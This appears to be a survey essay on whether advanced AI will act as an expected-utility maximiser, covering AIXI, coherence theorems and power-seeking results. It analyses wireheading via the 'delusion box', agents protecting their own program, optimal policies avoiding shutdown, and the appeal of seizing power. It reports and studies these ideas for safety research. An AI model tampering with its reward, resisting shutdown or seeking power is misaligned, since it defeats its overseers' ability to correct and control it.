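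Levine considers the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, and presents alongside it a model from neuroscience called *active inference*. In this model the goal is a probability distribution g over observations, and the agent acts to make its observations probable under g. For example, a creature whose g gives nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C will put on a coat when it gets cold. If we define the utility of a series of observations x₁, x₂, … as the sum of log g(xₜ), this part of the model is ordinary expected-utility maximisation. But the agent also values information about the world for its own sake, as a less computationally demanding substitute for planning far ahead, so it will sometimes accept lower expected utility to learn something.

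Developers shape these systems by training them on a numerical reward, which Omohundro and Yudkowsky had to make the argument without. As in the maze, however, the trained system need not adopt that reward as its own utility function. Levine thinks a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

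## 2011–2026: AIXI as a model of a machine that could be built

The argument from ideal intelligence depends on AIXI being the agent that machines approach as they improve. Some of the support for this came from theorems about AIXI's performance, such as Hutter's proof that it is Pareto optimal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that these theorems establish very little. Other researchers pointed out that AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world and that it would tamper with its own reward if it could.

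### A prior that experience cannot correct

AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length. This matters little for prediction, because a different language adds at most a fixed number of errors. An agent has no such guarantee, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter use this to build a very bad prior. Take any policy that a computer can carry out, such as always going the long way. Now consider an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's usual prior predicts while the agent follows this policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is in the class that AIXI considers, so every universal prior gives it some weight, and some give it a lot. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior *dogmatic*:

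$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ν is the threatening environment, ξ is the usual prior and ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.1 and we rescale the weights to add up to 1, the threatening environment gets a weight of 10/11 and the usual prior gets 1/11.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and we average them over the robot's lifetime. The robot's expected reward for leaving the long way is at most 1/11, or about 0.09, because it gets nothing in the threatening environment and at most 1 otherwise. If always going the long way has an expected reward of 0.6 under the usual prior, it has the same expected reward under the dogmatic prior, so the robot never tries the stairs. In general, AIXI with a dogmatic prior keeps to the chosen policy as long as that policy's expected reward under the usual prior is more than ε.

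While the robot goes the long way, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so its experience never changes the ten-to-one odds.

It is hard to say what is wrong with the odd programming language behind this prior. With ε at 0.1, it needs only 4 extra bits to run any program written in the usual language. In the other direction, a translator mainly needs to contain descriptions of the usual language and the favoured policy, and "always go the long way" has a short description. So we can't reliably exclude dogmatic priors by requiring a language that translates easily into a familiar one. Leike and Hutter think such languages should count as unnatural, but they know of no successful definition of a natural one.

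If an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its dogmatic prior keeps it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, it does worse than an agent that guesses by tossing a coin. On Legg and Hutter's intelligence scale, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score as close to the minimum as we like, if the scale uses the usual prior. If we instead choose the scale's language badly, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

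Leike and Hutter prove a stronger result for agents with a finite lifetime. For any policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI would follow exactly that policy for its whole life. The forecast that machines will come to resemble AIXI therefore implies nothing about their behaviour until someone specifies the prior.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones.

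This proof does not use the dogmatic prior. If two policies, A and B, act the same way up to some point and then differ, there is a program that replays the history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. B does worse than A in that environment, so B does not Pareto-dominate A. The same argument applies to every other policy that differs from A, so A is Pareto optimal whatever it does. Even a robot that drives into walls is Pareto optimal, because some environment rewards it for driving into walls. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is still correct, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

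### Replies about optimality

Genewein and colleagues explain in their report for Google DeepMind that other agents earn more than AIXI in some environments, but none has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter's results don't contradict this. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior also has the highest possible expected reward under its own prior, even though that prior rules out the stairs.

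So the reply works only if the prior is good. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language may matter in practice. They suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor on it. A system that had learned from many records of people using stairs would probably give the threat very little weight. But the data would then determine much of what the system did, and we couldn't work out how it would behave from the definition of AIXI.

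Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. Leike and Hutter describe one such agent, BayesExp. Its average shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whatever the language. To achieve this, BayesExp has to try actions that it expects to lose a great deal of reward or to be extremely dangerous. The guarantee is also limited because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. If a robot breaks itself on the stairs and can never earn reward again, it counts as doing as well as any policy could from there.

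### Agents inside the world they predict

AIXI considers only environments that a program can simulate. No program can simulate AIXI, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. Its formula also assumes that AIXI will choose every later action, so it cannot represent an accident that damages the part of AIXI that chooses.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, argues that a better approximation to AIXI would not be enough for agents that are part of their world, because they must also solve problems of a different kind. It grants that AIXI describes one aspect of realistic agents, their approximate Bayesian updating over a good enough set of hypotheses. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) had already proposed a measure of intelligence for embedded agents, whose environment runs their program and can change it.

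Much of the later mathematics concerns the related problem of how an agent can predict other agents as capable as itself. Suppose two robots share a corridor, and each starts with a list of policies that the other might follow. If a robot's list includes the other's real policy with a positive probability, Bayes's rule will eventually make that robot's predictions accurate. Game theorists call this condition a *grain of truth*.

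*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why this condition is hard to satisfy. Each robot works out its best response to its own list, and that response may not be on the other robot's list. Adding it changes the other robot's predictions, which may change that robot's best response to one that is missing from the first robot's list. The lists therefore have to contain the best responses to themselves from the start. AIXI's list doesn't, because it contains only computable environments and AIXI's own policy is not computable.

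A *reflective oracle* avoids this circularity. It is an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of printing 1 is above a given threshold, even if the program can consult the oracle too. When the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. This rule is needed for programs such as one that checks whether it is more likely than not to print 1 and then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would print 0 after "yes" and 1 after "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, so the random answers are allowed.

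*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, replaces AIXI's class of computable environments with the larger class that programs can compute using such an oracle. A program with the oracle can also compute the best policy for this larger class, so the class contains the agents that reason about it. In the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike concludes that these agents have a grain of truth even when their environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

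*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth and colleagues, gives a limit-computable solution and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. This removes the logical obstacle but doesn't produce an agent that a real computer could run. *Embedded Agency* also warns that models based on reflective oracles have several major limitations.

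AIXI predicts its percepts and treats its own actions as free choices made from outside the world. Meulemans and colleagues describe an *embedded* agent that also predicts its own actions, using hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself. In place of a reflective oracle, they use a predictor they call the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that such a predictor exists.

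An agent that predicts itself can choose differently from AIXI. Suppose two identical copies of an AI each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if neither does, they get 1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. An AIXI-like agent treats its copy's choice as fixed. If q is the probability that the copy cooperates, refusing has an expected value of 1 + 4q and cooperating has an expected value of 3q, so the agent always refuses. The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice. If it is certain that the copies will act alike, it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from refusing, so it cooperates.

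Both agents maximise expected reward, but they use different expectations. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the embedded agent's reasoning follows from a preference for simple hypotheses, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. If they are right, machines should approach an ideal other than AIXI, one that behaves differently when it meets a copy of itself.

### The delusion box

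AIXI receives its reward as part of its percept, and a capable agent might learn to control its percepts. In 2011, Ring and Orseau studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* using an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. As part of each action, the agent can give the box a program that replaces what the world sends with anything the agent chooses.

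An agent that maximises reward will set the box to show a reward of 1 in every cycle. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn full reward in every world without a box. So the agent will use the box once

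$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For a delivery robot that averages 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make the agent confident enough to reach it.

They then consider agents with other aims. One seeks a particular series of observations and uses the box to produce them whenever that is quicker than acting in the world. Another tries to predict its observations and uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box mostly alone, because it learns nothing from data it wrote itself.

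The same problem therefore arises for any agent whose utility depends only on its observations. Such an agent has no reason to care how those observations come about, so it would value a picture of a parcel at the right door as much as an actual delivery. Reward works as a stand-in for a goal about the world only while the agent has no easier way to get reward than by achieving that goal, and a more capable agent is more likely to find an easier way.

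Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's program. In a simple case where the only alternative program is a useless one, a reward maximiser that fully understands its environment behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The box gives it full reward for as long as its program stays intact, so it only has to protect the program. Omohundro expected a chess robot to protect itself so that it could win more games, but this agent protects itself to keep receiving reward from the box and does nothing for its owner.

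Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems, but the reasoning about reward is simple enough to be convincing. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, turned the problem into a small grid world. One square lets the agent replace all its rewards with the largest number the software can handle, about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by following the rules.

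Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way out. The agent first learns a model of the world, and then calculates utility from what the model implies about the world:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, such as where the parcel has been. Suppose a robot sets the box to show a delivered parcel. The history includes that action, so the model might give a probability of only 0.02 that the parcel has arrived. If a real delivery has a utility of 1 and a failure has 0, showing the fake picture has an expected utility of 0.02. Actually delivering the parcel might have one of 0.98, so the robot does that instead.

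The designer of such a robot has to describe a parcel before the robot has learned its model, and then hope that something in the model matches the description. Hibbard accepts that this won't work in arbitrary environments, but expects it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world. He supports the proposal with two examples and gives no general proof.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) keeps the reward signal but treats it as evidence about an unknown true utility function. If a delivery robot jams its reward sensor at 1, the sensor reads 1 whether or not the robot makes a delivery, so the reading is no longer evidence of a successful one.

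Under each of these proposals, an agent can predict and plan as well as AIXI without sharing its goal of maximising reward. The delusion box is therefore a strong objection to giving a powerful maximiser that goal, but it isn't evidence that the machines companies train will have it. Whether they will depends on what training with reward produces in a neural network.

### Approximations of AIXI

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, an early approximation of AIXI that a computer could run. It replaces AIXI's list of all programs with models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and replaces complete planning with a sample of simulated futures before each move.

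Its test problems included Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck, and finding a goal square on a 4-by-4 grid. It also played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays rock again after winning with rock and otherwise plays at random. With enough computing time, it could reach optimal play, according to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026). These were useful demonstrations in 2011, but all three problems are tiny.

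Like AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Most practical reinforcement learning is *model-free*, meaning that the system learns directly which actions lead to high reward. Kim and Lee designed AIQI, the first universal agent to work this way. It uses Bayes's rule to weigh hypotheses about its own future reward, without simulating the environment. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except for a small share of actions chosen at random.

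Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually performs within any chosen margin of the best possible policy. The proof assumes a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can supply. AIXI has no such guarantee. With performance scaled from 0 to 1, no agent that never acts randomly can be guaranteed a margin below 0.25 in every environment. AIQI's guarantee has the same weakness as BayesExp's, though, since it compares the agent only with the best performance still possible after any accidents.

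They also ran a simplified AIQI on the three test problems, eight times each. With limited computing time, it did better than MC-AIXI-CTW on all three because it spends no time planning. The older program needs orders of magnitude more computation to reach its best performance.

AIQI and AIXI can still make different choices from the same experience. Suppose each learns from the records of another robot, which often took the stairs but usually rushed and fell. The records show that the stairs led to success 10% of the time, and that careful steps were safe. AIQI compares 0.1 for the stairs with 0.6 for the long way, so it goes the long way. AIXI can work out that it could take the stairs carefully, so it does. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can go wrong in this way when it learns from another agent's behaviour. If AIQI controls the robot itself for long enough, its random actions will correct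 the mistake.

So an agent can come close to the best possible performance without AIXI's model of the world or its planning. This supports the claim that real systems could approach AIXI's performance, since they don't have to copy its design, but it weakens the claim that they would act like AIXI in unfamiliar situations.

### Pretraining as universal prediction

*From AGI to ASI*, a report by Genewein and colleagues, makes the most developed recent case for connecting AIXI to real systems. It treats AIXI as a limit that increasingly powerful systems can approach but never reach.

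Comparing AIXI with a trained language model needs care, because AIXI is a way of learning and the model is the result of learning. Genewein and colleagues say that we should compare AIXI with a network's design and training method together, or compare the trained network with an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialised system may still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI eventually wins as the tests cover more and more of the computable tasks.

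The link to today's systems is *pretraining*, the first stage of a language model's training, which lowers the model's loss on a huge collection of text. Solomonoff's predictor does extremely well by the same measure. If a 20-bit program generates a text, the predictor's total loss is at most 20 × 0.69, or about 14, however long the text is. Genewein and colleagues suggest viewing pretraining as a resource-limited approximation to this kind of prediction, one that improves with scale.

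Prediction is only part of AIXI. The report cites work, including Kim and Lee's, suggesting that a predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. The rest would be explicit planning and decision-making on top of the predictor. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far today's agent software, or further training by reinforcement learning, provides these.

Meulemans and colleagues describe a difference that weakens the connection. Developers typically use the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for a policy, then reinforce whatever worked in the past, whereas AIXI keeps using its predictor to forecast what will happen next. A system could therefore start from an excellent predictor and end up with a policy that doesn't plan as AIXI does.

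Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AIXI has not been the main driver of progress in AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately tell engineers how to build a modern engine. Current models still have clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. The report concludes that its arguments for taking the present approach to superintelligence are neither complete nor conclusive.

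These weaknesses also matter for the forecast about behaviour. AIXI Labs predicts convergence towards AIXI only for reinforcement-learning agents that learn continually and plan over long horizons. Current models meet this condition only in part, but developers are working on both abilities, so future models may well meet it.

### What an upper limit says about motives

Even if machines do approach AIXI's performance, this would not settle what drives them, and Leike and Hutter give a simple reason why. An agent could look up its actions in a table that lists AIXI's action for every possible history up to some cycle, then repeat a single action forever after the table runs out. If the score discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per cycle, a table covering 90 cycles is enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score.

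The agent is a table with no model, plan or utility function, and it stops doing anything useful after the 90th cycle. Nobody could build the table, because it would be far too large and AIXI's actions are uncomputable. But the example shows that it is logically possible for an agent to score close to the maximum without containing anything like AIXI's reasoning.

Real machines may well need general methods such as prediction and planning, because they are too small to store such tables, but the same methods can serve different goals. One robot might value reward, and another might value parcels at the right doors. If the only way to earn reward is to deliver parcels, both make the same deliveries and get the same score. If they then find a delusion box, the robot that values reward uses it, while the other goes on delivering parcels.

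Genewein and colleagues use the upper limit to discuss what machines could do, and this doesn't matter for that purpose, but it matters a great deal for predicting what machines will try to do. A machine near the limit would probably notice a delusion box, but we would need to know its goals to predict whether it would use the box.

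## 2018–2024: The objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that every machine can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. If so, the forecast that advanced machines will be representable this way is uninformative.

### A utility function for twitching

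The proof treats whole histories as outcomes. Take any policy π that picks one definite action after each history, and give every complete history h the utility

$$u(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would have taken}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever the environment does, and no policy can get more, so π maximises expected utility. Any policy with some chance of acting differently gets less. If π acts at random, we can count every action it might take as correct, and it still gets the maximum.

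Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the point with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Suppose a delivery robot lies on its side in a corridor, twitching its wheels next to a parcel. The function above assigns 1 to exactly that series of twitches and 0 to getting up and delivering the parcel.

With this function, the robot satisfies all four VNM axioms, because it ranks lotteries over histories by expected utility. The conclusion of the coherence argument is therefore true of the robot, and of every other machine, without any premise about dominated strategies. But this conclusion predicts nothing about what the robot will do next, because it would be maximising some utility function whether it twitched again, got up or rolled down the stairs.

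Shah objected to the step from "maximises some utility function" to "goal-directed", which roughly means that a system acts in similar ways across situations, gathers resources and makes certain results more likely. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* describes Shah's argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Most replies to Shah have tried to find that connection.

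### Which outcomes count

Money pumps seem to show that some behaviour is inconsistent. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined whether they do in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, but an observer sees a series of actions over time. To call the series inconsistent, we have to decide what the agent was choosing between.

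Like Omohundro's driver, the agent in Ngo's example travels in a circle, paying $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back. This looks like a mistake if outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, because the agent has paid $150 to return to where it started. But the agent may just like round trips, which is a preference it can have if outcomes are whole histories of the world.

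Ngo has two main objections to using momentary states. The first is that doing so excludes some reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years, because there may be no single later moment with enough evidence to show whether the author succeeded. The second is that the agent never returns to quite the same state. After the round trip it is older, has new memories and may be sunburnt, and it could care a great deal about the sunburn without violating any theorem.

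We normally ignore such details, so we can still call the trip wasteful, but that judgement depends partly on our own view of which differences matter. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions but still stood by the broad argument.

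### What a restriction rules out

*A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, requires utility to depend only on the state of the world at some final time. Wentworth and Lorell reply to the objection by saying that the coherence argument was never about utility functions over arbitrary things.

A small decision tree shows how this makes some behaviour inconsistent. A robot enters a building by the front door or the side door. From either door it can go to room A or room B, where it stays until the end. Only the final room matters, so there are two utilities, u(A) and u(B), and four possible policies:

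| From the front door | From the side door | Utilities that make the policy optimal |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | u(A) at least as high as u(B) |
| B | B | u(B) at least as high as u(A) |
| A | B | only u(A) = u(B) |
| B | A | only u(A) = u(B) |

The last two policies are optimal only if the robot has nothing to gain or lose by its choice. Wentworth and Lorell prove a general version for worlds without chance, in which the agent always sees the complete state. If a policy sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A at the same time step, it is optimal only if the final states it reaches from A and from B have equal utility. If these equalities link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care which final state it reaches.

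The twitching robot fails this test if it could reach any room at every step. It stays in whichever room it starts in, so all the rooms would have to be equally good.

Sometimes we can find an inconsistency without knowing the final utilities. In *Coherence of caches and agents* (2024), Wentworth considers agents that store an estimate of how useful each state is for reaching a good final state. Suppose a robot stores a value of 0.9 for the lobby, but the best place it can reach from there has a stored value of 0.7. Those two numbers can't both be right, whatever utilities the robot assigns to final states.

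The theorem rules out no behaviour if the final state records how the robot got there. One commenter on the toy theorem added the route to the room, so that "A by the front door" and "A by the side door" became different outcomes. A robot that likes to go straight ahead can then choose A from one door and B from the other. Another commenter pointed out that if the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths meet, every path is the best way to reach wherever it ends. Wentworth called this technically correct. In practice, though, many different routes lead to indistinguishable results, so the restriction does exclude real behaviour.

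An older version of the reply concerns preferences over resources instead of final states. Yudkowsky's pizza customer wastes a penny only if the customer wants pennies and doesn't care about the order of the swaps. Wentworth thinks it is easy to argue that future systems will use money, energy and similar resources efficiently, because developers care about these resources and can measure them. A critic in the same discussion accepts that developers will shape what systems prefer, but thinks there is a huge step from having sensible preferences about a resource to maximising it. A delivery robot, for example, could avoid wasting electricity without trying to get as much of it as possible.

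These replies show that "expected-utility maximiser" can be an informative description, but each adds an assumption about what the machine cares about that the axioms do not supply. Wentworth now argues that if a system makes and carries out long-term plans, it must behave roughly as if it maximised a utility function over distant outcomes. Wentworth also conceded, in reply to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024), that none of the classic theorems shows that a powerful agent must be an expected-utility maximiser in a non-trivial sense. Such a theorem would first need a mathematical definition of a powerful agent.

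### Pressure from inside

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but denies that this makes the coherence argument empty. An observer can always invent preferences that make a system's behaviour consistent, but the system may have other preferences, which may conflict with one another.

In Grace's example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. The program may have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants a good membership and low costs, and weighs them differently in each comparison, both the program and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses, because it is wasting money that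 they all value.

Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed on average. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start valuing one particular series of trades. It will then waste less, and so pursue much the same aims more effectively.

This is a claim about probabilities, and Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions under which the pressure would change an agent that nobody else is modifying. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be large enough to matter to it, and it must respond by becoming more consistent and be able to alter its own preferences. People often fail one of these conditions, and Grace notes that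 they still make Allais's choices. The pressure may often be too weak to matter.

Grace's argument is persuasive for a system that already has something like preferences. But it gives the twitching robot no reason to change if nothing inside the robot would count the twitching as a loss. We can't tell from behaviour alone which kind of system we have.

### Goals and mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a reward function, which represents its goal, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

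Suppose a robot takes the short cut when the stairs are dry and the long way when they are wet. At least four explanations fit:

- It wants to arrive quickly without falling, and plans well.
- It wants the opposite, and always picks the action that is worst for its goal.
- It wants to perform exactly these actions, and does so. This is Shah's utility function again, with a reward of 1 for each expected action.
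- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this policy whatever the goal.

Watching the robot for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This matters for building machines that help people by inferring their goals from their behaviour. Whatever such a machine does, there is some possible goal for which its loss is at least half the loss from the worst possible combination of policy and goal.

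Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't tell us which one is right either, if we measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as Armstrong and Mindermann do. Suppose the shortest program for the policy has 1,000 bits. Every explanation that fits contains enough information to compute the policy, so none can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. The fourth explanation needs only the policy's own program and a few extra bits for "the reward is always zero, and the planner ignores it", so it is close to the minimum length. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few bits, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first.

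The proof assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation we would accept for a human's behaviour is much longer than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of human goals and errors has to specify the size of every such bias. A chess program's real goal and planner might be about as short as the absurd alternatives, but even then simplicity would give us little reason to prefer them.

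People manage to guess one another's goals, often in similar ways. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and which mistakes they make, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. To work out a machine's goals, developers can also study its design, training and internal workings.

### Adding a distribution over goals

Another way to get predictions is to ask what most goals would lead a machine to do, since we don't know which goal it has. Alex Turner and colleagues took this approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which turned part of Omohundro's prediction about survival and resources into a theorem. They define the power of a state roughly as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

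Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and then settle permanently in one of three rooms. Take a reward function that makes being off the best of these four outcomes. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for any one of the rooms gives a function that makes staying on the best choice. There are three such swaps, so for every reward function that favours switching off, three favour staying on. If all four outcomes are equally likely to be the best, a patient maximiser stays on with probability 3/4.

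*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) points out that the theorem guarantees nothing about any one optimal policy. For example, a robot that gets the most reward for being off will switch itself off. The prediction therefore depends on how likely each goal is, and swapping rewards between outcomes treats all outcomes alike.

The result depends much less on maximisation. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends it to any way of choosing that depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes. For example, a robot that always seeks the outcome with the lowest utility also stays on with a probability of 3/4, because three of the four candidates for the worst outcome are rooms. The VNM axioms therefore don't explain why the robot is likely to stay on in this example.

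*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, predicts that trained policies will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function used to train them, insofar as they optimise that function. But developers don't pick reward functions at random, and Mikulik's maze shows that a trained system may not pursue the reward it was trained on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the 2021 version of Turner's theorem does not support the conclusion that AI systems will pursue their goals in catastrophic ways.

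### Tarsney's analysis

According to Tarsney, the earlier theorems are also limited because they assume particular kinds of goals and environments. His own version covers any finite decision tree and any expected-utility maximiser. He draws the agent's utility function at random, favouring no outcome in advance and excluding only functions that value every outcome equally. An option gives the agent more power if it leaves a wider range of lotteries within reach.

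If one option offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival fits this pattern because a robot that survives can usually still do nothing, which gives roughly the same results as being destroyed. Free information also fits, because the agent can always ignore it.

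Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in these cases having more options may not matter. Suppose going left leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going right offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. A maximiser goes left if it prefers A to B and right if it prefers B to A, so an agent with random preferences is equally likely to go either way.

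Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. To predict the choice, we need to know which kind of agent is more common.

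The prediction becomes much stronger for a machine with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximiser would find such power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt would require it to give up too much. In a world of many competing agents, where none can come close to absolute power, the argument may yield few predictions.

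Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, but a machine might also be averse to the act of seizing power, much as Shah's robot cares about its own twitches. If we know nothing about the machine's goals, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so Tarsney thinks seizing power could still be the more probable choice. But developers can try to train the aversion in, and he doesn't argue that real machines' goals will be close to random.

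### Measuring goal-directedness

Since 2024 some researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is, instead of asking whether any utility function fits it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, proposes a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, which compares two ways of predicting a system's actions. The first assumes that the system imperfectly maximises a given utility function, choosing better actions more often, and fits the system's reliability to the data. The second assumes that all available actions are equally likely. The score is how much higher the average log probability of the system's actual actions is under the first method than under the second.

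Suppose a robot chooses between two routes each morning. The short cut is better on half the mornings and the long way on the other half, always by the same amount of utility. If the robot takes the better route 90% of the time, the best model of it as a maximiser gives that route a probability of 0.9. The score is then

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37$$

The highest possible score is ln 2, or about 0.69. A robot that takes the short cut every morning scores 0, because it picks the better route only half the time and knowing the utility function doesn't help us predict its choices.

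This turns the predictive reading of "maximiser" into a number, but the number depends on which utility functions we allow. Including one that rewards taking the short cut for its own sake gives the second robot the full 0.69, and including Shah's function gives the maximum to any system that acts predictably. The measure is useful only once someone has chosen a suitable set of possible goals.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, avoids this difficulty by assigning the model a goal. It uses the model's performance on simpler subtasks to estimate how well the model could do on a longer task, then compares that estimate with its actual performance. For example, a model isn't fully using its abilities for the goal if it measures blocks accurately when measuring is the whole task, but carelessly when it needs the measurements to build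 a tower. Most models in the study fell short in this way. The method measures how far a model pursues an assigned goal, but not what it would pursue without one.

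## 2019–2026: What training by reward produces

The axioms do not specify an agent's utility function, but developers train most leading AI systems partly with a numerical reward. One argument for treating that reward as the utility function is that training favours whatever earns high reward, so it should produce a system that maximises reward. Whether this follows depends on how reward changes a neural network.

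### What a reward changes

Many systems learn by a *policy gradient* method. Suppose the network takes action a after history h and then earns a total reward R. The training procedure changes each adjustable number w in the network, called a *weight*, by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, R\, \frac{\partial}{\partial w} \log \pi(a \mid h)$$

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and η scales the size of each step. Moving w in the direction of the derivative makes that action more likely. A higher reward makes the step larger, and a reward of 0 leaves w unchanged.

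For example, a delivery robot might have a single weight, w, and choose the short cut with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). It starts with w = 0, so it is equally likely to go either way, and η is 1. If it takes the short cut and earns 1, w rises to 0.5 and the probability of the short cut rises to 0.62. If it instead goes the long way and earns 0.6, w falls to −0.3 and the probability of the short cut falls to 0.43. Each reward makes the action that earned it more likely, but the short cut's larger reward has a larger effect. If the short cut always succeeds, the robot will tend to choose it more often over many trips.

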